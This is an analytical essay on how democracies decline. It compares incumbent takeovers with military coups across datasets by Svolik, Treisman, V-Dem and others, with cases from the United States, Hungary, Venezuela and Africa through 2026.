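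Roosevelt's court-packing plan was written as a general rule, but its immediate benefit would have gone entirely to him. It would have been slow to reverse, because justices serve for life, and a later president's easiest response would have been to add more of them. The plan did not touch elections or the press, so Roosevelt would have been as easy to vote out as before. But it would have removed the strongest remaining check on a president who already dominated Congress. Hugo Chávez's allies did much the same when they enlarged Venezuela's supreme court in 2004. The plan therefore counts as attempted aggrandizement, even though Roosevelt wanted it to carry out policies that voters had just endorsed.

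Roosevelt's own party stopped the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee, which had a Democratic majority, condemned it, and on 22 July the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send it back to committee. By then Roosevelt needed it less, because the court had begun upholding economic laws like his in March. The justice who changed sides, however, had cast his decisive vote in private before Roosevelt announced the plan. By the summer of 1941 Roosevelt had filled seven of the nine seats through ordinary vacancies.

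### The United States in 2025 and 2026

Congress did much less to restrain the U.S. president in 2025 than in 2024. The legislative constraints component of V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.86 to 0.61, a drop of 29 percent, though Nord and colleagues call it one-third. Judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. The country's overall score on the index fell from 0.75 to 0.57, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries.

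The legislative score reflects experts' judgements of how likely Congress is to question or investigate unlawful conduct by the executive. Nord and colleagues also cite events that can be counted. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all of them on minor matters. The administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had appropriated, and Trump dismissed inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies from within, at no fewer than 17 agencies. The American case therefore only partly fits the puzzle of reforms that are legal and voted for, because Congress did not vote for many of these steps and opponents have challenged them in more than 600 lawsuits.

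The administration says it is restoring democratic control. The constitution gives the executive power to the president, so in its view the officials who use that power must answer to him. In a February 2025 executive order, Trump argued that independent agencies had escaped accountability to the president and, through him, to the voters. The administration also says its predecessor turned the justice system against political opponents. Supporters add that Trump won the 2024 election and that a Congress led by his party is free not to investigate him.

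The Supreme Court has partly agreed. In May 2025 it let Trump keep members of two independent boards out of office while their lawsuits continued, but in early 2026 it ruled against his tariffs. Trump called the justices "fools" and imposed a new 10 percent tariff under a different law. Nord and colleagues describe this as circumventing the court, though a government that loses under one statute is normally free to try another.

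The argument about Congress is the weakest part of the defence. One party has controlled the White House and both chambers many times in the past century, but V-Dem's score for legislative constraints was never as low as in 2025. Congress rejected Roosevelt's court plan even though his party held an enormous majority.

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticize the report in a commentary printed with it. They call some conclusions overstated and object to inflated language, arbitrary category boundaries and averages that give populous countries more weight. But they defend the data, don't dispute the score, and describe the American decline as the big story of the year.

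In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised a more basic challenge, arguing that expert coders may have become more pessimistic without any matching change in the facts. Countable indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little global decline. V-Dem researchers replied that they had found little sign of growing pessimism among their coders. That exchange concerned global trends before Trump's second term, but the worry is reasonable for the United States, where academics lean heavily against the president. Coder pessimism may mean that the true fall is smaller than 0.18, though it can't explain the dismissals or the unspent money.

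The index also could not reflect changes in election quality in 2025, because V-Dem rescores those indicators only in election years. Events that year gave reason for concern. In March Trump ordered changes to election rules without going through Congress, including a requirement to prove citizenship when registering to vote, and the courts blocked many of them. The Justice Department sued 24 states that refused to hand over voter records. At Trump's urging, Texas redrew its congressional districts to favor Republicans, and California's voters then approved a map that favored Democrats.

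The Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, so the administration's changes had not stopped voters from defeating the president's party. That is the most important thing the test of losing office can show, though a midterm does not put the presidency at stake. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will provide better evidence of why the legislative score fell in 2025. If oversight returns as soon as the majority changes, the fall mostly reflected one party's deference to its leader, but if the administration ignores the new Congress's demands, the damage went beyond that deference.

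### Hungary in the summer of 2026

Viktor Orbán's defeat in April 2026 gave his successor, Péter Magyar, the power to change the constitution without any other party's support. Sadurski (2026) observes in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment* that 54 percent of the vote produced more than two-thirds of the seats both in this election and in Orbán's 2022 victory.

The office-holders Magyar wanted to replace included President Tamás Sulyok, whose term ran until 2029, and Péter Polt, a former chief prosecutor under Orbán who was then president of the Constitutional Court. The presidency is largely ceremonial, but the president can delay laws or refer them to the court. The government published its draft of the 17th Amendment on 22 June. Parliament passed it three weeks later by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz and its ally boycotted the session, according to Statement's *Hungary Moves to Oust Orban-Era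 President in Constitutional Overhaul*. Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026) reported that Sulyok signed the amendment and said the presidency no longer served as any kind of check.

The amendment ended the president's term outright. It also set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which ended the mandates of Polt and three colleagues. The think tank OSW notes that this age limit also applied before 2012. Under the amendment, the judges will again elect their own president, and the court can again review laws on public finance, a power Orbán's majority had taken away.

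In *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Nóra Chronowski defends President Sulyok's removal as an exceptional and temporary step towards restoring the rule of law. Magyar's party, Tisza, had promised it in its manifesto, whereas Orbán had not campaigned on a new constitution in 2010. The next president will serve until a new constitution takes effect, for at most five years, and nothing barred Sulyok from standing again. Chronowski also argues that Sulyok had not acted as a check. In 2025 he signed without comment an amendment that let a minister suspend dual nationals' citizenship, with no legal remedy. The ordinary way to remove a president was impeachment, which required proof of an intentional breach of the constitution and left the final decision to the Constitutional Court.

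Critics liken Magyar's methods to Fidesz's, and Human Rights Watch does so explicitly in *Hungary rushed constitutional changes undermine rule of law* (2026). In *The removal of high public office holders* (2026), the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a Budapest human rights group, accepts that some removals could be lawful but says the grounds must be narrow, clear and set in advance. Amnesty International's Hungarian branch wanted impeachment instead, according to Logos Press's *Hungary returns to EU rule of law controversy over constitutional reform*. *‘Restoring’ the Rule of Law*, a European Conservative article hostile to Magyar, argues that a president's term outlasts a parliament's so that new governments have to work with someone they did not choose.

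Chronowski concedes that Fidesz used similar clauses to end the terms of the head of the Supreme Court and the data protection commissioner, and that European courts later ruled against Hungary in both cases, but argues that those removals undermined the rule of law while this one serves it. That argument relies on the intent test, and Orbán also claimed a good purpose, saying he was completing Hungary's transition from communism. A clause that names one office and immediately ends one person's term fails the equal-treatment test no matter who writes it.

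The court provisions are easier to defend. IACL-AIDC Blog's *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players* suggests that the case for removing office-holders depends on how much they can block and how they have used that power. A constitutional court can annul laws, while a weak president facing a large majority can do little more than delay them. By this reasoning, Magyar had a better case against Polt than against Sulyok. Restoring the court's power over budgets also limits Magyar's own government, which aggrandizing leaders rarely do.

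The amendment's twelve-year limit on total service in parliament has attracted less attention than other parts of the package, though it affects elections most directly. Fidesz told the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, that the limit could permanently bar former members from re-election, as Gondola's *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026) reported. The limit applies to every party, but Tisza had no seats in parliament before 2026, so nearly all the politicians excluded in the near future will be Magyar's opponents.

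The court provisions therefore look mostly like repair, while the removal of the president and the limit on lawmakers repeat Fidesz's method. Sereg (2026) reports in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* that the Venice Commission will consider questions from both Sulyok and the government on 11 and 12 December. Later choices will matter more than the Commission's opinion. If Tisza fills the vacant court seats alone and keeps an electoral law that turns 54 percent of the vote into a constitutional majority, Magyar will have taken over Orbán's system without dismantling it.

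### Takeovers that the executive does not lead

The five tests, as people usually apply them, look for a head of government who benefits. Riedl and colleagues identify another pattern, which they call elite collusion, in which citizens lose power to a group of politicians, business owners or criminals who share it, and no single leader has to gain much.

After Peru's Congress lawfully removed President Pedro Castillo in 2022, it did several things that aggrandizing presidents do. In 2024 it disqualified two members of the board that appoints and disciplines judges. It also narrowed the legal definition of organized crime while prosecutors were investigating many of its own members. That year it restored a second chamber, a change voters had rejected by a huge margin in 2018. Meanwhile the presidency stayed weak, and in October 2025 Congress also removed Castillo's successor, Dina Boluarte.

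In Guatemala, the attack on democracy came from prosecutors. After Bernardo Arévalo, an anti-corruption candidate, won the presidency in 2023, the attorney general's office seized electoral records, tried to suspend his party and argued that the election was void. Months of protest, led by Indigenous organizations, and pressure from abroad helped him take office in January 2024. Courts can do similar harm. Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved the party that had won the 2023 election, banned its leaders from politics for ten years, and removed one prime minister in 2024 and another in 2025. Thailand was already an autocracy by V-Dem's scores, so the court was blocking a return to democracy rather than ending an existing democracy.

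Criminal groups can narrow voters' choices without holding office. Before Mexico's 2024 elections, gunmen killed more than thirty people who were running or hoping to run, mostly for local posts.

Counts of incumbent takeovers leave such cases out. The test of whether incumbents can lose office works for Guatemala, where prosecutors tried to cancel the voters' choice, but works badly for Peru, where voters can replace every legislator and still face the same bargain among their successors.

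Collusion can also help a single ruler take power. Around 2000 the leaders of Nicaragua's two main parties, Arnoldo Alemán and Daniel Ortega, agreed to split control of the courts and the electoral council. They also lowered the vote share needed to win the presidency in one round from 45 percent to as little as 35. Ortega won with 38 percent in 2006 and has held power since.

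## What share of democratic breakdowns come from incumbents

Researchers attribute most outright democratic breakdowns either to soldiers who remove a government or to leaders already in office. Soldiers caused most of the breakdowns in Svolik's 2014 count, but incumbents caused more than soldiers did in the 2019 count. Other researchers' estimates of the incumbents' share run from about two-fifths to more than three-quarters, so the figure of four in five is at the high end. Incumbents seem to have overtaken soldiers as the more common cause since the end of the Cold War, but much of that change happened because coups became rarer.

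### Svolik's two counts

In *The hunt for stable democracy*, Svolik (2014) counted 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Military coups caused 55 of them (61 percent) and incumbent takeovers 27 (30 percent). Of the other eight, six happened during civil wars and two during popular uprisings. In an incumbent takeover, an elected leader undermined the central features of democracy, most often by abolishing or manipulating elections.

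For the 2019 count, Svolik used Freedom House's annual ratings, which sort countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. Freedom House downgraded countries from Free or Partly Free 197 times between 1973 and 2018. Svolik attributed 88 of these downgrades (45 percent) to executive takeovers, 46 (23 percent) to military coups, 21 to political instability, 15 to further repression by unelected rulers and 14 to civil conflict. The other 13 did not fit any category.

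Incumbent takeovers were the largest group over the whole period, but not a majority. The claim that they make up four in five breakdowns covers only the years since the 2000s, and it probably leaves out instability and civil conflict, which Svolik counts separately. Of the 134 breakdowns over the whole period that were either takeovers or coups, 88 were takeovers, or 66 percent.

The two counts differ partly because they cover different years. The 2014 count includes the 1950s and 1960s, when armies overthrew elected governments in Pakistan, Burma, Nigeria and many other countries. Freedom House's ratings begin in the early 1970s, so the 2019 count excludes those decades.

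The definition of a breakdown matters as much. Svolik found 90 breakdowns in 220 years by the older definition, or about one every two and a half years. The 197 downgrades happened in only 46 years, or more than four a year. A downgrade requires much less than a breakdown, and a country can be downgraded twice, from Free to Partly Free and later to Not Free. Counting downgrades mostly adds takeovers by incumbents. A coup against an elected government is usually a breakdown by any definition, but a country whose leader slowly tilts the elections may be downgraded long before it stops being a democracy.

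### Were the countries democracies to begin with?

Some of the downgrades in the 2019 count are weak examples of democratic breakdown, because a country that Freedom House rates Partly Free may not have been a democracy. Russia, one of Svolik's main examples of a takeover, was already Partly Free when Freedom House downgraded it in 2004. Treisman (2021) notes in *Is democracy in danger?* that about two-thirds of Partly Free cases fall short of democracy on Polity, a scale from −10 to +10 on which democracies score at least 6.

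Treisman counted only countries that lost Freedom House's Free rating, and used Svolik's definitions of coups and takeovers. Incumbents caused 76 percent of these losses and coups 23 percent. Removing the doubtful cases therefore raises the incumbents' share. But a country that drops from Free to Partly Free may still be a democracy. Freedom House downgraded Hungary this way in 2019, and voters removed Orbán seven years later.

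Treisman also sorted the breakdowns in the Polity data and reported those in the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, which records whether countries hold competitive elections. The last column of the table leaves out wars, invasions and other causes to make the counts easier to compare.

| Count | Years | What counts as a breakdown | Coups | Incumbents | Incumbents' share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
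| Svolik, 2014 | 1789–2008 | End of a democracy | 61% | 30% | 33% |
| Treisman, Lexical Index | Early 1800s–2019 | End of electoral democracy | 51% | 39% | 43% |
| Treisman, Polity | Early 1800s–2018 | Score falls below 6 | 44% | 49% | 53% |
| Svolik, 2019 | 1973–2018 | Loss of Free or Partly Free rating | 23% | 45% | 66% |
| Treisman, Freedom House | 1972–2020 | Loss of Free rating | 23% | 76% | 77% |

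The first three counts cover nearly the same two centuries, but the incumbents' share ranges from 33 to 53 percent. Whether incumbents account for most breakdowns can therefore depend on how researchers define and code a breakdown.

Some cases also involve both an incumbent and the army. In 1951 Panama's president dissolved parliament, set aside the constitution and suspended the Supreme Court's judges, and the military removed him in response. Treisman codes this as an incumbent takeover because the president acted first, but a researcher who looked at how the crisis ended would call it a military coup.

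### How the takeover share can rise without more takeovers

Suppose that in an average year a fraction *t* of the world's democracies ends through an incumbent takeover and a fraction *c* through a coup. Takeovers then make up *t* / (*t* + *c*) of these breakdowns. If *t* and *c* are equal, the takeover share is one-half. If coups then become a quarter as common while the rate of takeovers stays the same, *c* falls to *t*/4 and the takeover share rises to four-fifths.

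Svolik describes a similar change, with incumbent takeovers only slightly more frequent than coups before the 1990s but making up four in five breakdowns since the 2000s. Treisman finds that the yearly rate of breakdown by coup fell sharply in all three datasets and ended below the rate for takeovers. The rate of takeovers was not unusual by historical standards. On this evidence, takeovers became more common than coups mainly because coups became less frequent.

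Rau and Stokes (2025) seem to contradict this in *Reply to Fiscella*, where they describe a distinct rise in democratic erosion over the past 25 years. But the number of democracies has also grown. The V-Dem figures in the survey by Nord and colleagues show 36 democracies in 1975 and a peak of 95 in 2016. If each democracy faced the same yearly risk of a takeover, there would be about 2.6 times as many takeovers in 2016 as in 1975.

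Bermeo's *Supplemental Material* (2016) to her article on backsliding lists twelve coups against democracies between 1958 and 1969, then five in each decade from the 1970s to the 2000s. The number of democracies more than doubled over those four decades, so the risk of a coup in any one democracy fell by more than half. Incumbent takeovers became more numerous, but no more likely in any one democracy.

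These figures also allow a rough check of the four-in-five claim. If the coup risk fell by a factor of 2.6 and the takeover risk did not change, the takeover share would rise from one-half to about 72 percent. The calculation mixes two datasets that define democracy differently, so it cannot show whether the gap between 72 and 80 percent reflects more takeovers or only looser counting.

Coups may have become less common partly because many democracies have grown older. Svolik (2014), in *Which Democracies Will Last?*, estimates that a new democracy has a 1 in 33 chance each year of ending in a coup, and that the chance drops to about 1 in 200 after roughly two decades. Over twenty years, those annual risks add up to a 46 percent and an approximately 10 percent chance of a coup, respectively. The risk of a takeover by the incumbent shows no such drop. Fragile democracies disappear early, so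 part of the fall in coup risk may reflect which democracies survive, but that alone would not explain why the risk from incumbents persists among the survivors.

Few older democracies have collapsed, so there is little recent evidence on this. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, an essay sceptical of global democratic decline, names only two relatively established democracies that collapsed in the 2010s. Thailand fell to a coup and Venezuela to its incumbents.

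### The coups that still happen

Bermeo describes the same fall in coup risk. The probability that a democracy would face a coup attempt reached a thirty-year low after 1995, and the probability of a successful one dropped almost to zero in the early 2000s. Both rose slightly towards 2010 but stayed well below their 1960s levels.

According to Bermeo, the share of successful coups that were promissory rose from 35 percent before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards. The later figure is based on only 13 coups, 11 of them promissory. The earlier figure is slightly uncertain because the supplement gives eight promissory coups out of 22 (36 percent) in its table but seven out of 21 (33 percent) in its text.

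A single case can change the later figure substantially. The supplement codes the Fijian coup of 2000 as non-promissory, but the article appears to count it as promissory. Reclassifying it would raise the share to 92 percent. Such details are too small to explain the increase. Bermeo's coding covers only what the coup leaders promised in their first formal statements.

### Gradual decline since the 1990s

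Lührmann and Lindberg (2019), in *A third wave of autocratization is here*, count episodes of decline instead of breakdowns, using V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. An episode starts when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year. It can include up to four years without further decline, and it counts only if the total loss reaches 0.1. This method picks up slow declines that a yes-or-no measure of democracy would miss. They found 217 episodes between 1900 and 2017, of which 75 began in democracies.

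Before 1994 there were 28 episodes of decline in democracies. Coups and similar seizures of power caused 39 percent of them, self-coups 32 percent and foreign invasions 29 percent. Since then there have been 47 episodes, and 33 of them (70 percent) were cases of democratic erosion, which is close to what Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement. Decline also became slower. In the median episode, the largest one-year loss fell from 31 percent of the democracy scale before 1994 to 8 percent afterwards.

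Lührmann and Lindberg found no erosion in democracies before 1994, perhaps partly because of how they classified cases. They treat Hitler's destruction of the Weimar Republic as a self-coup, although Germany's democracy score had fallen gradually for three years before he took office in 1933. Earlier takeovers may often have begun slowly and ended with a sudden break.

The 70 percent figure also refers to episodes, many of which do not end in dictatorship. By 2017, 18 of the 33 cases of erosion had led to a breakdown, five had stopped short of one, and ten were still going on. Coups, invasions and self-coups always ended the democracy, so the other 14 episodes were all breakdowns. Erosion therefore caused 18 of the 32 breakdowns since 1994, or 56 percent. If all ten unfinished cases had also ended in breakdown, the share would be 67 percent. Incumbents' share would be higher if some of the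 14 sudden breakdowns were self-coups, but Lührmann and Lindberg's text does not separate self-coups from coups after 1994.

Other researchers dispute the idea of a "wave". Tomini (2021) considers autocratization important but argues that the metaphor explains little and misdirects the debate. Cassani (2024), in *Reassessing the Wave of Autocratization Hypothesis*, finds that the size of the trend depends on definitions and measures, but that some trend appears under all of them. Neither objection affects the finding that most of the recent decline in democracies has been gradual.

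In V-Dem's newer figures, Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005, but they do not sort the countries by route to autocracy. In 20 of the 44, the decline came soon after a period of democratization. The total includes existing autocracies as well as democracies such as Italy and the United Kingdom, and the report partly attributes sub-Saharan Africa's decline to military coups in the Sahel. Media censorship increased in 32 of the 44 countries and repression of civil society in 30, but neither identifies the route, because a junta can do both as easily as an elected president.

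The Carnegie Endowment's list of countries that have backslid since 2005 has the same problem. It includes Brazil and India, where elected governments led the decline, and Egypt and Myanmar, where the army took power.

All the counts by route also give countries equal weight, whatever their size. By V-Dem's measures, the average country is now about as democratic as in 1995, but the average person lives with the level of democracy of 1978, mainly because some very large countries have declined. Weighting breakdowns by population would probably make the incumbents' share much larger. V-Dem now classifies India and Indonesia as electoral autocracies, and both declined under elected leaders, while the democracies that soldiers have overthrown in recent years are much smaller.

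### Are the experts too gloomy?

Freedom House relies on expert judgement, as V-Dem does, so these counts, like V-Dem's score for the United States, may reflect coders growing gloomier. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, suggest that growing news coverage of democratic decline may be one cause. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for coders who are consistently harsh or lenient, but it assumes that each coder's standards stay constant. If all the coders grow harsher together, the scores will fall even if nothing has changed in the countries they rate.

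Little and Meng's main evidence against a global decline in democracy is that incumbent parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Leaders who weaken democracy usually do so to stay in power, so a decline should have made such losses rarer. Winners' vote shares have also tended to shrink. Of the 234 leaders who reached a term limit between 2000 and 2018, 60 tried to get around it and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend over time. Governments have, however, jailed more journalists since about 2000, though the number murdered has fallen since about 2008.

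Pessimism among experts could inflate the share of breakdowns attributed to gradual takeovers. Experts cannot easily miss a coup, because soldiers seize public buildings and announce that they are in charge. A gradual takeover enters the counts only when experts lower a country's score past a threshold. Harsher coding would therefore add takeovers but not coups. If six of the 18 breakdowns that Lührmann and Lindberg attribute to erosion were counted only because experts were too pessimistic, erosion's share would fall from 56 to 46 percent.

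V-Dem researchers tested for this kind of bias in a survey of 334 of their own experts (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues 2025, *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*). Of the respondents, 88 percent said that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. The researchers asked roughly half of them about the world first and their own country second, and reversed the order for the rest. If pessimism about the world affected how experts judged their own countries, those asked about the world first should have rated their own country's trend lower. They averaged 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

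The same survey asked whether restaurants in the expert's country had got better or worse. Experts who had first thought about global democracy gave significantly more negative answers, by 0.08. This shows that thinking about global democracy made them gloomier in general, but the researchers conclude that experts can keep such gloom out of judgments about their own field.

This experiment weakens the case for bias but does not rule it out. Plausible effects range from a drop of 0.11 to a gain of 0.02, so the experiment could have missed a modest bias. Only about a fifth of V-Dem's 2024 experts took part. One extra question is also unlikely to reproduce the effect of a decade of alarming news on people who mostly already believed that democracy was in decline.

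Outside evidence supports the same conclusion but has similar limits. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* finds that experts on the United States who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than those who had not. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their reply to critics, Little and Meng note that none of the critics disputes the flat trend in election results. They add that the tests published by then did not directly examine whether bias changes over time.

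Little and Meng's argument is stronger against claims about the world as a whole than against counts of breakdowns, which depend on a small number of countries. They accept that backsliding has occurred in Hungary and Venezuela, and a dozen such cases could barely change an average across about 200 countries. Treisman's comparison shows that takeovers by incumbents have also overtaken coups in the Lexical Index, which relies less on general impressions of a country, though its coders still have to judge whether an election was competitive. Expert pessimism may therefore exaggerate how far incumbents have overtaken soldiers, but it is unlikely to have created the change.

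### The coups since 2020

The counts of democratic breakdowns by route all end too early to include the recent run of coups in Africa. Lührmann and Lindberg's ends in 2017, Svolik's in 2018 and Treisman's latest in 2020. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* runs to early 2026 and lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies since 1945. But it covers coups against every kind of government, so its totals don't show how many democracies fell.

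African soldiers seized power, or decided who would hold it, eleven times between August 2020 and the end of 2025. Most of these coups did not overthrow a democracy.

| Coup | Whom the soldiers removed or bypassed | Was the country a democracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Mali, August 2020 | Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta, re-elected in 2018 | Doubtful |
| Chad, April 2021 | The lawful successor to Idriss Déby, who had died; the army chose Déby's son | No |
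| Mali, May 2021 | Bah Ndaw, interim president after the 2020 coup | No |
| Guinea, September 2021 | Alpha Condé, in a disputed third term | No |
| Sudan, October 2021 | The civilian half of an unelected transitional government | No |
| Burkina Faso, January 2022 | Roch Kaboré, re-elected in 2020 | Yes |
| Burkina Faso, September 2022 | Paul-Henri Damiba, leader of the January coup | No |
| Niger, July 2023 | Mohamed Bazoum, elected in 2021 | Yes, by a minimal test |
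| Gabon, August 2023 | Ali Bongo, whose family had ruled since 1967 | No |
| Madagascar, October 2025 | Andry Rajoelina, re-elected in 2023 while most rivals boycotted | Doubtful |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | Umaro Sissoco Embaló, who had dissolved parliament | Doubtful |

Only the coup in Niger and the January 2022 coup in Burkina Faso clearly removed presidents who had won competitive elections and still governed under them. Mali is less clear. Keïta had won two elections, but before the coup large crowds had protested against a court decision that overturned about thirty legislative results, mostly to his party's benefit.

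*Understanding the Resurgence of Coups in West Africa* reports that before a coup removed Guinea's President Condé, he changed the constitution to secure a third term, cracked down on the opposition and held flawed elections. Treisman's rule attributes a democratic breakdown to whoever acted first, so it would attribute any loss of democracy in Guinea to Condé rather than to the officer who overthrew him. The article also reports that Assimi Goïta, who led both coups in Mali, has repeatedly broken promises to hold elections.

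Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 after Aung San Suu Kyi's party won an election by a landslide. Myanmar is another doubtful case, because its constitution already reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the military.

Incumbents also ended democracies in these years. Hungary, El Salvador, Tunisia, Indonesia and Mexico all counted as democracies in 2017 and as autocracies by V-Dem's scores for 2025, though Mexico is so close to the threshold that its classification is uncertain. Elected leaders led the decline in all five. Counting these cases and the two clear coups, takeovers would make up five of seven breakdowns, or 71 percent. Adding all four doubtful coups would lower the share to five of eleven, or 45 percent. Both figures are rough, because the list of takeovers is incomplete and a standard loose enough to include Guinea-Bissau would also add takeovers in other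 half-democratic countries. The share may have fallen from four in five, but showing that would require a full count of the years since 2020.

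## Counting self-coups and incumbent takeovers

Some researchers who count democratic breakdowns start with countries that stopped being democracies and look for the cause. Others count what leaders did, whether or not a democracy ended. Three datasets of the second kind contain 495 takeovers, 147 self-coups and 83 "autocoups", respectively. They cover somewhat different years, but the totals differ mostly because the researchers define an event differently.

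### What each count includes

*Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) uses the broadest definition. It counts any event in which a ruling executive significantly reduces the formal or informal limits on his or her power, for example by closing a parliament or evading a term limit. The definition covers democracies and autocracies, and the examples include Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Xi Jinping in China. Baturo and Tolstrup argue for counting takeovers in both together partly because a long takeover can begin in a democracy and end in an autocracy, as in Venezuela. They combined eleven existing datasets with their own coding and found 495 events by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019.

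Goldsmith counts 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022, using a stricter test that requires each to be both sudden and illegal. Goldsmith drew on eight earlier datasets and found large discrepancies between them. Another 90 incidents came close but did not meet every criterion. Including them would raise the total to 237, so more than a third of the plausible cases depend on how strictly a researcher reads the evidence.

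In the doctoral thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, Zhu (2024) focuses instead on how long leaders stay in office. Zhu defines an autocoup as the extension of a leader's time in office beyond the original limit by extra-constitutional means, which can include formally legal steps that defeat the purpose of the limit. Zhu dropped 229 of the 279 leaders in Baturo and Tolstrup's data because they had gathered power without trying to stay longer, then added 33 new cases, for a total of 83.

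Zhu argues mainly that because a coup cuts a leader's tenure short, its counterpart should be an act that prolongs tenure. An extended term is also easier to observe than an increase in power. Zhu adds that it would be illogical for leaders to gather power only to hand it to a successor. This is less convincing, because a leader can use the extra power before the term ends, and the successor may belong to the same party.

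The tenure rule groups together very different events. Alberto Fujimori's closure of Peru's congress in 1992 does not count until the 1993 constitution let him run again. Vladimir Putin's move to prime minister in 2008 counts, although it was not clearly illegal, because he kept control of Russia through the new president, Dmitry Medvedev. Zhu also includes Fernando Henrique Cardoso, whose allies in Brazil's congress amended the constitution to let him seek a second term. He won and left office on schedule, and Brazil remained a democracy.

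Even one researcher's total can differ considerably between publications. Zhu's *Autocoups Redefined* (2024), a paper from the same project as the thesis, covers the same years with nearly the same definition. It lists 110 cases, including 51 in Africa, while the thesis lists 83, including 36 in Africa.

### Venezuela under three definitions

Venezuela shows how much the definitions matter, because its leaders used so many methods. The table applies each rule to four events there.

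| Event | Baturo and Tolstrup | Goldsmith | Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999: an assembly writes a new constitution and closes Congress | Yes | Arguable: sudden, and in defiance of one court ruling, but the judges later gave way | Yes: it allowed immediate re-election |
| 2004: the legislature enlarges the Supreme Court | Yes | No: a statute authorized it | No: Chávez's term stayed the same |
| 2009: voters abolish term limits | Yes | No: a referendum approved it | Yes |
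| 2017: a new assembly takes over the legislature's work | Yes | Yes, if Maduro had no right to call it | No: his term still had more than a year to run |

Baturo and Tolstrup's definition therefore covers all four events, and Goldsmith's covers one or two. Zhu's covers the two that prolonged Chávez's rule, but Zhu counts a leader's repeated attempts as one case. Nicolás Maduro's 2018 re-election might count as another, since Zhu also includes elections that exclude the opposition so thoroughly that there is no real competition.

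Tunisia has the opposite pattern. Kais Saied's suspension of parliament in 2021 fits Goldsmith's definition of a self-coup almost perfectly. But Saied was still in his first term when Zhu's data ended in 2023, so the suspension was not an autocoup by Zhu's definition. Baturo and Tolstrup's data end two years before the suspension.

### Most self-coups happen in autocracies

According to a widely repeated estimate, there were 148 self-coup attempts between 1946 and the start of 2021, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. The estimate became public in a *Washington Post* article in January 2021, nearly four years before Goldsmith published a similar total for a different period. It probably came from the researchers who created Colpus, a dataset of coup types. Two of them, John Chin and Joe Wright, wrote in *Asia Times* in December 2024 that their newer data contained 46 self-coups by democratically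 elected leaders since 1945.

About three in four of the 148 attempts took place in countries that were not democracies, so they could not have ended one. An autocrat's self-coup usually takes power from a ruling party, a junta or a parliament that voters never freely chose. Such events matter for the people who live under the regime, and they can turn a shared dictatorship into a personal one, but they provide almost no evidence about how elected leaders escape the control of voters.

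The 38 attempts in democracies amount to about one every two years worldwide. If four-fifths of them succeeded, as Chin and Wright's data would suggest, about 30 elected leaders carried out a successful self-coup in 75 years. Citing the total of 148 as evidence about democratic breakdown would overstate the number of relevant cases by a factor of four or five.

Dividing events by regime type has a drawback, though, because a takeover can change the regime while it is under way. If Venezuelan democracy ended in 2016, Maduro's 2017 assembly counts as an event in an autocracy, even though the takeover that made it possible began under a freely elected president. This is a practical reason to study democracies and autocracies together, as Baturo and Tolstrup do.

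In Zhu's thesis, 30 of the 83 autocoups (36 percent) took place in democracies, compared with 99 of 493 ordinary coups (20 percent). All but one of the 30 were in presidential systems. Zhu attributes this to the concentration of power in a president's hands, but it probably owes much to the definition of an autocoup, which requires a leader to extend their tenure illegitimately. Prime ministers seldom face term limits, so they can often stay in office for many years legally. Orbán, for example, could govern Hungary for 16 years without meeting Zhu's definition.

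### Are self-coups becoming more common?

Bermeo's list, which ends in 2013, shows executive coups becoming rare. Chin and Wright find the opposite trend, with a third of all self-coup attempts by elected leaders occurring in the decade to 2024. There were about 15 attempts in that decade and about 31 in the previous seven decades, so the yearly rate more than tripled.

The periods overlap very little, which explains part of the disagreement, but the definitions explain more. Only about one in five of the 46 self-coup leaders in Chin and Wright's data suspended or annulled the constitution, which Bermeo's definition requires. Over half of the attempts targeted the courts or the legislature, and around 40 percent aimed to undermine an election or keep its winner from taking office. Chin and Wright, like Zhu, include Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Both accounts could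 be right if open suspensions of the constitution became rarer while other illegal attacks on institutions became more frequent.

Some of the increase must also come from growth in the number of democracies, and recent attempts are better documented than those of the 1950s. Without a count of attempts per democracy, the data do not show how much more likely an individual elected leader has become to make an attempt.

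Zhu reports a similar change in Africa, where ordinary coups have become less frequent since 1991 and autocoups more frequent. But most African countries adopted presidential term limits only in the 1990s, so many earlier rulers had no limit to break. Zhu points out that more challenges to term limits do not mean leaders now break them more often than they obey them. Little and Meng's count, which starts from the leaders who reached a limit, shows no clear trend since 2000.

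Chin and Wright also say that self-coups have been the leading cause of democratic breakdown since the Soviet Union fell. But Lührmann and Lindberg attribute just over half of the breakdowns since 1994 to gradual erosion, which they classify separately from self-coups. These counts depend heavily on whether researchers classify a long takeover by its gradual beginning or its sudden end.

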